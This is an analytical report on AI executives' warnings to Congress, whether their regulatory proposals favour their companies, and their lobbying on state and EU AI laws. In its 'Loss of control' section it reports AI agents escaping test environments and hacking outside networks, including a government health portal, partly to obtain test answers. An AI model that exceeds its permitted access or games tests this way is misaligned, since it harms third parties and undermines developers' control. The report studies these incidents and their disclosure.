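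In November 2023, Tom Inglesby, an independent expert who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave a Senate health subcommittee a similar warning without committing to a date. In *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD* (Inglesby, 2023), he said that people could misuse AI to create dangerous viruses "now or in the foreseeable future." He called early studies by nongovernmental teams "quite worrying" and said that the risk clearly needed more study. His warning has held up better than Amodei's, mainly because it is harder to get wrong. Amodei took a bigger risk by giving a timeframe, but this made his warning more useful to legislators deciding how quickly to act.

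### Elections and jobs

Altman told senators in May 2023 that he was nervous about AI persuasion with a presidential election a year away. Randomised experiments have since shown that a conversation with a chatbot can change people's political opinions, so he was right that models would have this ability. But nobody has shown that AI persuasion changed the result of the 2024 election. As with biological weapons, the ability is much easier to demonstrate than the harm. Altman never said how many votes he thought AI might move, so even a good estimate of its effect wouldn't show whether he was right about the harm.

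Altman also forecast that some jobs would disappear and better ones would follow. In 2025, US payroll data showed employment falling among young workers in some of the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. Economists disagree about how much of the decline was caused by AI. The prediction of better jobs will take longer to test, because researchers would have to track what people who lost work did next.

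AI companies are among the most likely places for AI to replace skilled workers early, but this had not happened by mid-2026. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 didn't seem close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. This is only one company's view of one kind of job, and routine work may be easier to automate. Amodei had been more careful than Altman on this subject in 2023, when he told senators that AI's effects on employment didn't fit neatly into any of his three time periods.

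### Loss of control

In 2023, Altman wanted regulators to test whether a model could copy itself onto outside computers. Amodei suggested testing "the capacity for autonomous systems to escape control," which he counted among the long-term risks. Neither man gave a date for when systems might be able to do these things.

The first serious incidents became public three years later. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that both companies acknowledged in July 2026 that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other companies' networks. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests at the time. More cases followed:

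| System that the agents reached | Developer | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI confirmed its agents' role in July 2026 |
| Networks of three firms | Anthropic | Anthropic acknowledged breaches in July 2026 |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | The Australian prime minister announced it in September 2026 |
| US government sites, including the Census Bureau's | OpenAI | OpenAI disclosed it in September 2026 |

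These incidents support Amodei's statement to the Senate that AI systems would become harder to control as they gained autonomy and could act directly on the outside world. They fit Altman's proposed test for self-copying less well, because the agents don't appear to have been trying to spread copies of themselves. At Hugging Face they were trying to get the answers to a test, and in Australia the agent was researching medical spending. A regulator who had tested only for self-copying might have passed these agents.

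Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not what they did next. A sceptic could still reasonably blame careless testing instead of dangerous AI. The agent in the Australian case was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and better-designed test environments might have prevented several of the breaches. But that agent had an ordinary research task, failed to get non-public data from one government agency, and then hacked another agency's portal.

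The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI could threaten humanity. The known damage was limited, and people eventually found out what the agents had done. The incidents show that developers can temporarily lose control of an agent, which is a necessary step towards the disaster Amodei and Altman have described but far short of it.

Anthropic's official risk assessments were slower to change than Amodei's speeches. In June 2026, the company rated the risk of serious harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions as "very low." By September, it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe to "low," partly because of the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. This suggests that the company hadn't been exaggerating this danger in its technical documents and, if anything, had underestimated it.

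### What OpenAI reported late

The Australian breach is the best-documented delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released in November:

- **19 June:** An OpenAI agent hacks the portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs.
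- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, using an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Agency staff notice the email, about 36 hours after it arrived.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learns of the breach, nine days after the email.

OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell the agency, and had known about the breach for at least the last 29 of them. The period before it knew is in some ways more worrying, because an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system and the company didn't notice for weeks, so it couldn't warn anyone. Once it did know, OpenAI chose to delay, or at least failed to treat the matter as urgent.

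Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and told Altman he was disappointed. Albanese's own officials had also been slow, though by days rather than months. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

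The timing was awkward for OpenAI. Its email arrived in Australia early on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in California, the day the company called for mandatory national safety rules. Two weeks later, Altman asked the UN Security Council for fast and accurate reporting of AI incidents. The Australian case is a good argument for that proposal, because without a legal deadline OpenAI had decided for itself when to tell the victim.

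Outsiders also had to uncover some of the most embarrassing details. Stanciuc notes that the report of disconnected monitoring House Democrats raised with OpenAI came from Reuters. According to Stan, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached US government sites, Albanese said there had been dozens of cases of AI agents getting data they weren't allowed to see.

### Judging companies by their own evidence

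The companies produce much of the evidence for and against their own warnings. They choose which tests to run, own the model versions without safeguards, and hold the logs of what their agents did. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven leading AI companies, Anthropic, with a trial comparing people with and without AI help. A company that runs no such trials may look safer than one that runs them.

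Outside research is only partly independent of the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped pay for the large laboratory trial, which Anthropic co-sponsored through the forum. Each of the trial's two funders had a representative on its advisory board, though neither had authority over the design. Several researchers on the computer-based study worked at Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers. Inglesby's Senate testimony also cited Anthropic's work on biological risk.

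The laboratory trial is nevertheless the best reason to think that the companies haven't rigged the evidence. The researchers registered their main measure before they began and published a result that made AI look less dangerous than Anthropic's leaders had suggested. Anthropic had also published its own small laboratory pilot, which found no benefit from AI.

The bias probably differs by type of evidence. Companies are likely to disclose an alarming biology result sooner than a break-in at a government agency, because the biology result also advertises the model, while the break-in angers ministers and may lead to lawsuits. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their biological safeguards when they launched the products, while Australia waited almost three months for its email.

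If that is right, the public record may overstate how well the biological warnings have held up and understate the problem of controlling AI. Outside evaluators could correct this, but their access has been uneven. In September 2026, METR examined how well Anthropic's latest Mythos model could act autonomously. Anthropic disclosed no equivalent outside review of its conclusions about biological weapons, the danger Amodei asked senators to put first.

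## Would the rules they proposed have favoured their own companies?

Some of the proposed rules would have. Tighter limits on chip exports would hold back the Chinese labs that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and several of the testing rules would be much harder for open-weight developers to meet. But most start-ups would be exempt, so the proposals are a poor fit for the familiar accusation that the companies want to overload start-ups with paperwork. The American companies with the most to lose are those large enough for the rules to cover but far smaller than the leaders.

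### Why an industry might ask for regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can help companies in ways they can't easily manage alone, such as by keeping out new competitors or fixing prices. Politicians go along with this because the companies have enough at stake to organise, while each member of the public loses too little to bother.

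Airlines are the classic example. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years of regulating American airlines. Stigler also cited the board, but he thought regulation had drawbacks for the companies that get it, because it gives small firms and outsiders more say over the industry than they would have in an open market.

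Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how self-serving rules can win public support. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also suited the bootleggers.

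Critics cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI companies as the bootleggers. The two groups do sometimes ask for the same thing in nearly the same words. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would limit preemption to functions that "Congress has expressly chosen to occupy." *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, a proposal from the pro-regulation campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the same phrase, followed by a similar list of examples. But this clause would keep most state laws in force, which a company backing regulation for its own profit would seem to have little reason to want.

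Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from something that raises its own costs. A company that tries to ruin a competitor by cutting prices loses money immediately and may never recover it. Raising the competitor's costs is safer, because the competitor then has to charge more or sell less even if it survives. The company gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own cost per unit.

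Capture can also make rules too weak. For a 2024 study of capture in AI policy, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation or an overemphasis on certain goals. The study collected opinions and didn't try to prove that capture had happened. Later evidence from the states is consistent with the experts' worry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Company lobbying could explain this, but modest bills are also easier to pass on any subject.

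### What a $10 million rule costs

Suppose a law makes AI developers spend $10 million a year on tests, reports and lawyers, whatever their size. The figures here are hypothetical.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if the law starts at $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $50 billion | 0.02% of revenue | 0.02% of revenue |
| Mid-sized developer | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
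| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | Nothing |

Without a threshold, the law would probably close the start-up, but the leader still might not profit. If it took over all the start-up's customers and kept 40% of the new revenue as profit, it would earn $8 million, less than the $10 million it spends on complying. It would need to drive out at least two such start-ups to profit. Fear that a start-up could grow into a large rival would be a stronger motive. At the same profit margin, removing a 1% chance of losing $5 billion in yearly revenue to a future rival is worth $20 million a year.

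With the threshold, the leader pays $10 million and the start-up pays nothing, so the rule slightly helps the start-up. Much of the argument about regulatory capture therefore depends on where the threshold is.

Anthropic's 2026 framework would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test does most to protect start-ups, because many could afford to train a model above the computing threshold. Using chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million.

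Anthropic has also raised its proposed revenue threshold, which would exempt more companies. Its July 2025 proposal would have covered developers with about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The 2026 revenue threshold is five times as high, although the duties for companies above it are also heavier. A company trying to burden small rivals would more likely have lowered the threshold.

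The mid-sized developer is worse off. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). A company at the $500 million threshold has 1/130 of that revenue but would face about the same fixed compliance costs. A company just below the threshold would also have a reason to stay there, since earning another $1 million could cost it $10 million.

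Mandatory delays can be far more expensive for the leader than paperwork. If a new model would bring it an extra $5 billion a year, holding the model back for 30 days postpones about $410 million of revenue, or 41 times the cost of compliance. A frontier company that asks for mandatory waiting periods is therefore asking for a rule that would be expensive for itself, unless its rivals have to wait too and its customers have no alternative.

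### Who pays for each proposal

| Proposal | Who pays | Who is exempt | Who has most to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Developers above a threshold | Smaller developers | New entrants to the frontier, open-weight developers |
| Pre-release testing | Developers of the most capable models | Developers below the threshold | Open-weight developers |
| Audits | Large frontier developers | Everyone else | Frontier labs that have done less safety work |
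| Limits on chip exports | Chip sellers | American AI developers | Chinese labs |
| No unevaluated models in government | Suppliers of those models | Sales to private customers | Chinese labs, open-weight developers |
| Antitrust exemption for safety work | Customers, if competition weakens | The cooperating companies | Any frontier lab left out |

Altman's 2023 licensing plan would have spared most start-ups but let the government decide which companies could build frontier models. Companies that could afford to build one but had no licence would have the most to fear. The Civil Aeronautics Board shows how badly licensing can go, but it decided whether the public needed another airline, whereas Altman wanted licences to depend on safety tests. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei similarly modelled his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies that aircraft are safe and doesn't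 consider whether the market needs another manufacturer. An agency with that narrower job would have fewer chances to protect existing companies, though it could still do so with slow tests or tests that suit existing models.

Testing puts open-weight developers at a particular disadvantage. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account." A closed developer can count its filters and monitoring as safeguards, but an open-weight developer mostly can't, because users can remove them. Two models with identical abilities could therefore get different results. The framework would also let the agency restrict access to a model already in use, which nobody can do once people have downloaded it. Treating open and closed models differently favours Anthropic, but it also reflects a real difference in risk,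 and a neutral regulator might well make the same distinction.

Audit requirements would mostly affect competition among the leading companies. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asked for large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Anthropic wanted risk reports at least every six months, with an outside evaluator publishing a review. Anthropic already published long risk reports, so complying would take it less work than it would take a competitor that publishes little. This reporting requirement is the most plausible way for Anthropic to raise a rival's costs, and the rival would be another frontier lab. But Anthropic also asked for fines that rise with worldwide revenue. A fine of 1% would cost the leader in the example $500 million and a company at the threshold $5 million, so the larger company would have no advantage there.

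Limits on chip exports are the clearest case of a rule that benefits the companies proposing it. Chip sellers lose Chinese customers, and Chinese labs lose computing power. These labs are serious competitors. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI openly called leadership in computing an economic priority as well as a safety strategy. Amodei may be right that democracies need a lead before they can slow down, and American start-ups would share the commercial benefit, but American AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, give up nothing under these limits.

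A rule can restrict Chinese models without mentioning China. OpenAI wanted federal agencies to ban from government devices any frontier system that hasn't had a recognised safety evaluation, and to stop buying products that rely on such systems in sensitive settings. This would apply equally to every country, but a Chinese lab might refuse to share what American evaluators need, or the evaluators might not want to work with the lab. OpenAI also wanted evaluations to cover each system as deployed, including its safeguards. An American start-up that builds a product on an open-weight model might then have to pay for its own evaluation, while one that builds on ChatGPT could probably rely partly on OpenAI's.

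A smaller clause in Anthropic's framework would create channels for large developers to warn the government and each other about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Stopping unauthorised distillation benefits Anthropic commercially by protecting its products from cheap imitation. It also has a safety purpose, since the imitation may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

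An antitrust exemption could do more harm than any other proposal, depending on how broad it is. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that competition law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised. OpenAI asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could share information on threats, tests and incidents. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing threat information.

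Sharing a warning about a hacker does little harm to competition, but agreeing on how fast to release models is much closer to what a cartel does, and would leave customers with fewer choices or higher prices. The Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop pretending that they need antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel." A start-up outside the agreement could benefit, however, by continuing to improve its models while the leaders waited. The risk to customers would be smaller if the government supervised any agreement and there were a public limit on what the companies could discuss.

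### The plans of summer 2026

Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for frontier AI within about five weeks of one another. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found their diagnoses and remedies remarkably similar. All three wanted outside testing of the most capable models and an American-led system, but they disagreed about how much power to give the government.

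| | Amodei, 10 June | Altman, 1 July, with OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June | Hassabis, 14 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Federal Aviation Administration | International Atomic Energy Agency | FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers |
| Who runs it | A federal agency, perhaps with private evaluators | An international forum, with a US testing centre at home | An industry-funded body under federal oversight |
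| Power to stop a release | Yes | No, in the domestic plan | Not at first, but later in the US market |
| Small company with a frontier model | Exempt unless it spends over $1 billion on research | Unclear | Covered |

The last row matters most for competition. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed to define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, with no exemption for low revenue. He wrote that start-ups and academics with weaker models would be exempt, but a small company that trained an unusually good model would not be. In the earlier example, that company could face a bill worth half its revenue. A revenue threshold makes more sense for competition, but a benchmark threshold makes more sense for safety, because a company's low revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous. Any legislature will have to trade safety against competition,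 or pay for the small company's tests.

Hassabis wanted the body to cover open and closed models from any country. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. This could eventually shut a Chinese open-weight lab out of the United States if its model failed. American open-weight developers would at least have representatives on the body's board.

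The frontier labs would provide much of their own regulator's funding and help design its first tests. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has a similar arrangement, of serving the brokerage firms that fund it more than investors. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although one consultancy found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. A body like this might favour AI companies by being too lenient with them, even if it excluded no one.

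Many of the industry's leaders praised the idea, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella. So did David Sacks, who preferred it to direct government regulation. His support fits poorly with his complaints about regulatory capture, since companies would have more influence over a body they pay for than over a federal agency. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear route to mandatory ones and independent audits. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

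OpenAI's domestic plan would impose less on OpenAI. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If the center missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, which would protect companies of any size from a long queue. With this framework in place, OpenAI also wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks, which would reduce the company's legal burden. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, found that OpenAI had specified preemption "far more fully" than the thresholds and measurements the system would need, which are the parts that would constrain the company.

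According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), Altman proposed a forum that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that follow them. American frontier labs would presumably supply much of that technology, so the incentive to comply would often be access to their products. A Chinese lab that stayed outside could find it harder to sell to member countries. Altman also wrote that the forum could govern the labs and guard against unsafe racing, but he would need to explain how it would inspect training inside a private data centre.

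### The case against the companies

In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, said that some large technology companies would rather not face open-source competitors and were stirring up fear of extinction to get laws against open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Both men had interests of their own, since Meta was giving away open-weight models and Ng was investing in start-ups.

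In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups. By August 2026, according to Kahn, he was warning against a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He expected long waits for approval and thought they would handicap the United States against China. He also considered AI "too powerful to centralize."

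Financial analysts see another way the companies could benefit. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), an Associated Press article, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook says the companies are building "a wall or a moat." He thinks they can attract investors, chipmakers and cloud companies by presenting themselves as the safest bet, leaving less for smaller competitors. This would work even without a law from Congress, so no threshold could prevent it.

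Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of unproven future threats draws attention away from existing harms, such as military uses of AI. The experts in Wei's study similarly worried about rules that overemphasise some goals. Shoker also listed hacking incidents, but her criticism is weaker there because Amodei had cited OpenAI's escaped agents as a main reason for his September proposal.

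Critics on both the right and the left have made this accusation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wanted regulation and thought Trump foolish to reject it, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules the two companies were promoting could create an oligopoly. Lonsdale could profit from that oligopoly, so his warning deserves more weight than a competitor's. But he is also a venture capitalist with other companies to protect, so it deserves somewhat less weight than it otherwise would.

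The strongest case that the rules would favour their own companies holds even if Altman and Amodei are sincere. As Axios points out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process. They also know more than any regulator about testing frontier models, so officials will tend to copy their methods, and companies that work differently will have to change. Rules can also expand, because a government could lower a testing agency's thresholds after an accident, when few legislators would be thinking about start-ups.

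Amodei wrote in June that with a fixed list of safety requirements, those that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance work, and that Anthropic had seen this problem in its own voluntary policy. Critics can also use this to argue that if Anthropic struggles to write useful rules for itself, Congress may impose large costs on everyone for little extra safety.

### The companies' replies

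Amodei answered Sacks's charge in August 2026, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and capability. Anthropic's published thresholds support his claim, because they exempt companies that earn less than $500 million and spend less than $1 billion on research. A company that wanted to stop start-ups from training models would be unlikely to propose that exemption.

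He had made a related argument in October 2025, when he said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them made no sense. This is convincing for start-ups that build products on Claude, but it hardly applies to those that train their own models, which compete with Anthropic. The thresholds are the better defence because they protect both kinds of start-up.

The rules would also bind the companies that proposed them. A veto over new models could block a whole generation of Anthropic's or OpenAI's products while a start-up kept selling a weaker model. But a leading company can still gain from a rule that binds it if the rule hurts its closest rivals more, as Salop and Scheffman showed. Amodei's answer covers smaller competitors but not companies on a par with Anthropic.

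Amodei also says that the need for computing power concentrates the AI industry with or without regulation. This is probably the companies' best reply. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, a $10 million compliance bill adds 1%, which would probably not keep out a newcomer who could raise the $1 billion. A long delay or a regulator that refuses newcomers could, so those deserve more of the critics' attention than paperwork does.

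A self-serving rule can still be a good one. Kahn compares AI with restaurants, which have to follow food safety rules that large chains can meet more easily than family businesses. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few diners would want the rules abolished. The comparison slightly understates the risk to competition, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. If only five companies can build the best models, losing one would reduce competition much more than a city losing a few restaurants. Even so, when a useful rule harms competition, it is usually better to fix that problem than to drop the rule.

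### Evidence that would settle it

Whether executives are sincere is a separate question from whether the rules they propose would favour their companies. Amodei could believe every warning he gives and still support rules that mainly protect Anthropic, and a cynical executive could support a rule that makes everyone safer. Evidence about motives can show legislators whose advice to trust, but they also need to know what the rule would do.

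Congress could test companies' motives with an amendment offering to pay for the evaluation of any frontier model from a company with little revenue. This would keep the safety benefit and remove much of the cost to newcomers. A company worried about safety should welcome the amendment, so looking for reasons to object would suggest that it wanted to keep out competitors. Anthropic has partly supported this idea by suggesting public or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they don't depend on the developers they assess.

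The companies' motives would also be easier to judge if their interests changed. If Anthropic fell behind OpenAI and still wanted a limit on the pace of development, commercial advantage would be a poor explanation. Sincere concern would be harder to believe if Anthropic pushed to lower the thresholds just as a smaller rival was approaching them, but the thresholds rose between 2025 and 2026.

Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reports that the October leak of Anthropic's draft bill put the company on the defensive. The draft's narrow veto doesn't fit well with the theory that Anthropic wanted to use strict licensing to exclude competitors. It fits better with the other kind of capture, in which companies settle for rules they can easily comply with.

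Share prices could show who investors expect to gain. A single rise in Anthropic's shares means little, as the jump after Amodei's November essay showed. But if news of a proposed rule repeatedly raised the shares of the company behind it while listed rivals' shares fell, that would suggest investors expected the rule to shift business to that company. If the shares of all frontier companies fell together, investors would be treating the rule as a cost. Most AI start-ups aren't listed, so researchers would have to track how many new ones start, how much money they raise and how long they wait for approval.

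Agreement from independent experts is the best evidence already available. Bengio's support for licensing and mandatory tests helps the case for those rules more than for export controls or an antitrust exemption, each of which would need its own independent support to persuade a legislator. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's plan would bring new accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Amodei could answer them most convincingly by supporting a version of the plan that gives Anthropic no advantage over its closest rivals.

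## Did the companies back the laws their leaders had called for?

The companies did not often back these laws, and they seldom backed the strong versions. OpenAI opposed the first major American bill that resembled what Altman had asked for, then asked Washington to override state AI laws, and supported binding federal rules only in September 2026. Anthropic has a better record. It gave lukewarm support to that first bill, endorsed a weaker one, and publicly fought an attempt to block state laws. But it asked California to cut back the stronger bill, and in 2026 it privately circulated a federal draft that would have overridden the state law it had endorsed.

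### The EU AI Act

OpenAI was lobbying in Europe before Altman testified to Congress. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, puts its heaviest duties on systems for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. In 2022, EU lawmakers were debating whether a general-purpose model should count as high-risk in itself, since people could use it for almost anything.

TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had argued against this. Using documents from freedom of information requests, it described a June 2022 meeting between OpenAI staff and Commission officials and a seven-page paper the company sent that September. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. It also objected to an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work, arguing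 that the Act's labelling rules would be enough.

OpenAI got most of what it wanted. The final EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the outcome.

The paper doesn't really contradict Altman's Senate testimony, because OpenAI sent it eight months earlier and Altman asked for licences for future models, not for anything like GPT-3. His remarks in London on 24 May 2023 are harder to defend. Eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, he said OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat two days later. In July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign.

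### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill was milder than Altman's 2023 plan because it didn't require a licence, and it was fairly close to what Amodei had asked for.

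OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should set the rules, because frontier AI affects national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon hadn't criticised a single provision, and that leaving California wouldn't help a company, since the bill covered anyone doing business there. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once a bill was proposed.

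Anthropic took a position of "support if amended" in July 2024. Its main requests make it possible to check whether the company wanted clearer duties or fewer of them:

| What Anthropic asked for | Effect on the bill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, penalise a developer only for lacking a safety plan, lying about it or creating an imminent danger | Weaker enforcement | Largely accepted |
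| Scrap a planned state office for frontier models | Weaker enforcement | Accepted |
| Consider the quality of the safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Clearer duty | Accepted |
| Drop a rule making cloud companies check the identity of large customers | Fewer duties, mostly for other companies | Rejected |

Only one of these was mainly a clarification. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions would prevent a catastrophe, so the state should punish bad outcomes and let companies work out the methods. This fits Amodei's warning to senators that rules without good measurement would be a rubber stamp, but it fits badly with his request at the same hearing for tests that a model must pass before release. Punishing a company afterwards is also a weak remedy for the kind of disaster he described, since the company might not be able to pay for the damage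 and nobody could undo it.

Wiener accepted many of the changes. On 21 August, the date of Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was substantially better and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs," though he wasn't certain. He did not endorse the bill, but even this tentative support set Anthropic apart from most of its industry, because Google, Meta and many investors opposed it.

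Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. IBM had made a similar argument to the Senate.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Senator Scott Wiener tried again in 2025 with a less demanding bill, SB 53. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that July, based on the advice of experts Newsom had convened after the veto. Large frontier developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The bill wouldn't require models to pass any test or give the state power to block them.

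Legislators weakened the bill further before it passed. In September, they removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. Late amendments also narrowed which employees could claim whistleblower protection (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

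Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, a few days after the audit requirement was removed from the bill. It said it would prefer a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Washington to agree on one. The endorsement matched Amodei's call for a transparency standard three months earlier. The bill would also require little new from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and said the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers were doing.

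OpenAI neither endorsed SB 53 nor campaigned openly against it. In August, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or agreed to testing with the federal government. The request was reasonable in that the EU code covers many of the same issues, but granting it would have left California relying on a voluntary agreement or a foreign regulator. Newsom signed SB 53 without the exemption, and OpenAI welcomed the law as a step towards harmonised national rules.

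New York's RAISE Act was tougher when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Clark said Anthropic had no official position, but he thought the bill was too broad and that fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, replied that it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Critics make roughly the same objection to Anthropic's own proposals, and the reply is much the same.

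Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite based on SB 53. The rewrite dropped the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Both companies then spoke well of the law and called for a federal one. They were therefore most comfortable with state laws that couldn't block their releases.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. OpenAI had asked for something similar that March in its proposals for the administration's AI action plan. It wanted the federal government to spare American companies from "overly burdensome state laws" and offered a voluntary partnership in return. It argued that state rules would help China catch up.

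OpenAI's request for preemption would have been easier to defend with a national framework, but the company's offer included no binding federal duty to replace the state duties it wanted to remove. Under that offer, it would have had fewer obligations than SB 1047 would have imposed and far fewer than Altman had proposed in 2023. Still, asking for preemption isn't the same as endorsing the House's text.

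Amodei opposed the moratorium in his June op-ed, arguing that ten years was far too long for a technology that could change the world in two. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July. Anthropic's opposition put it at odds with the White House, a disadvantage for a company that sells to the federal government.

### The Senate Commerce talks of 2026

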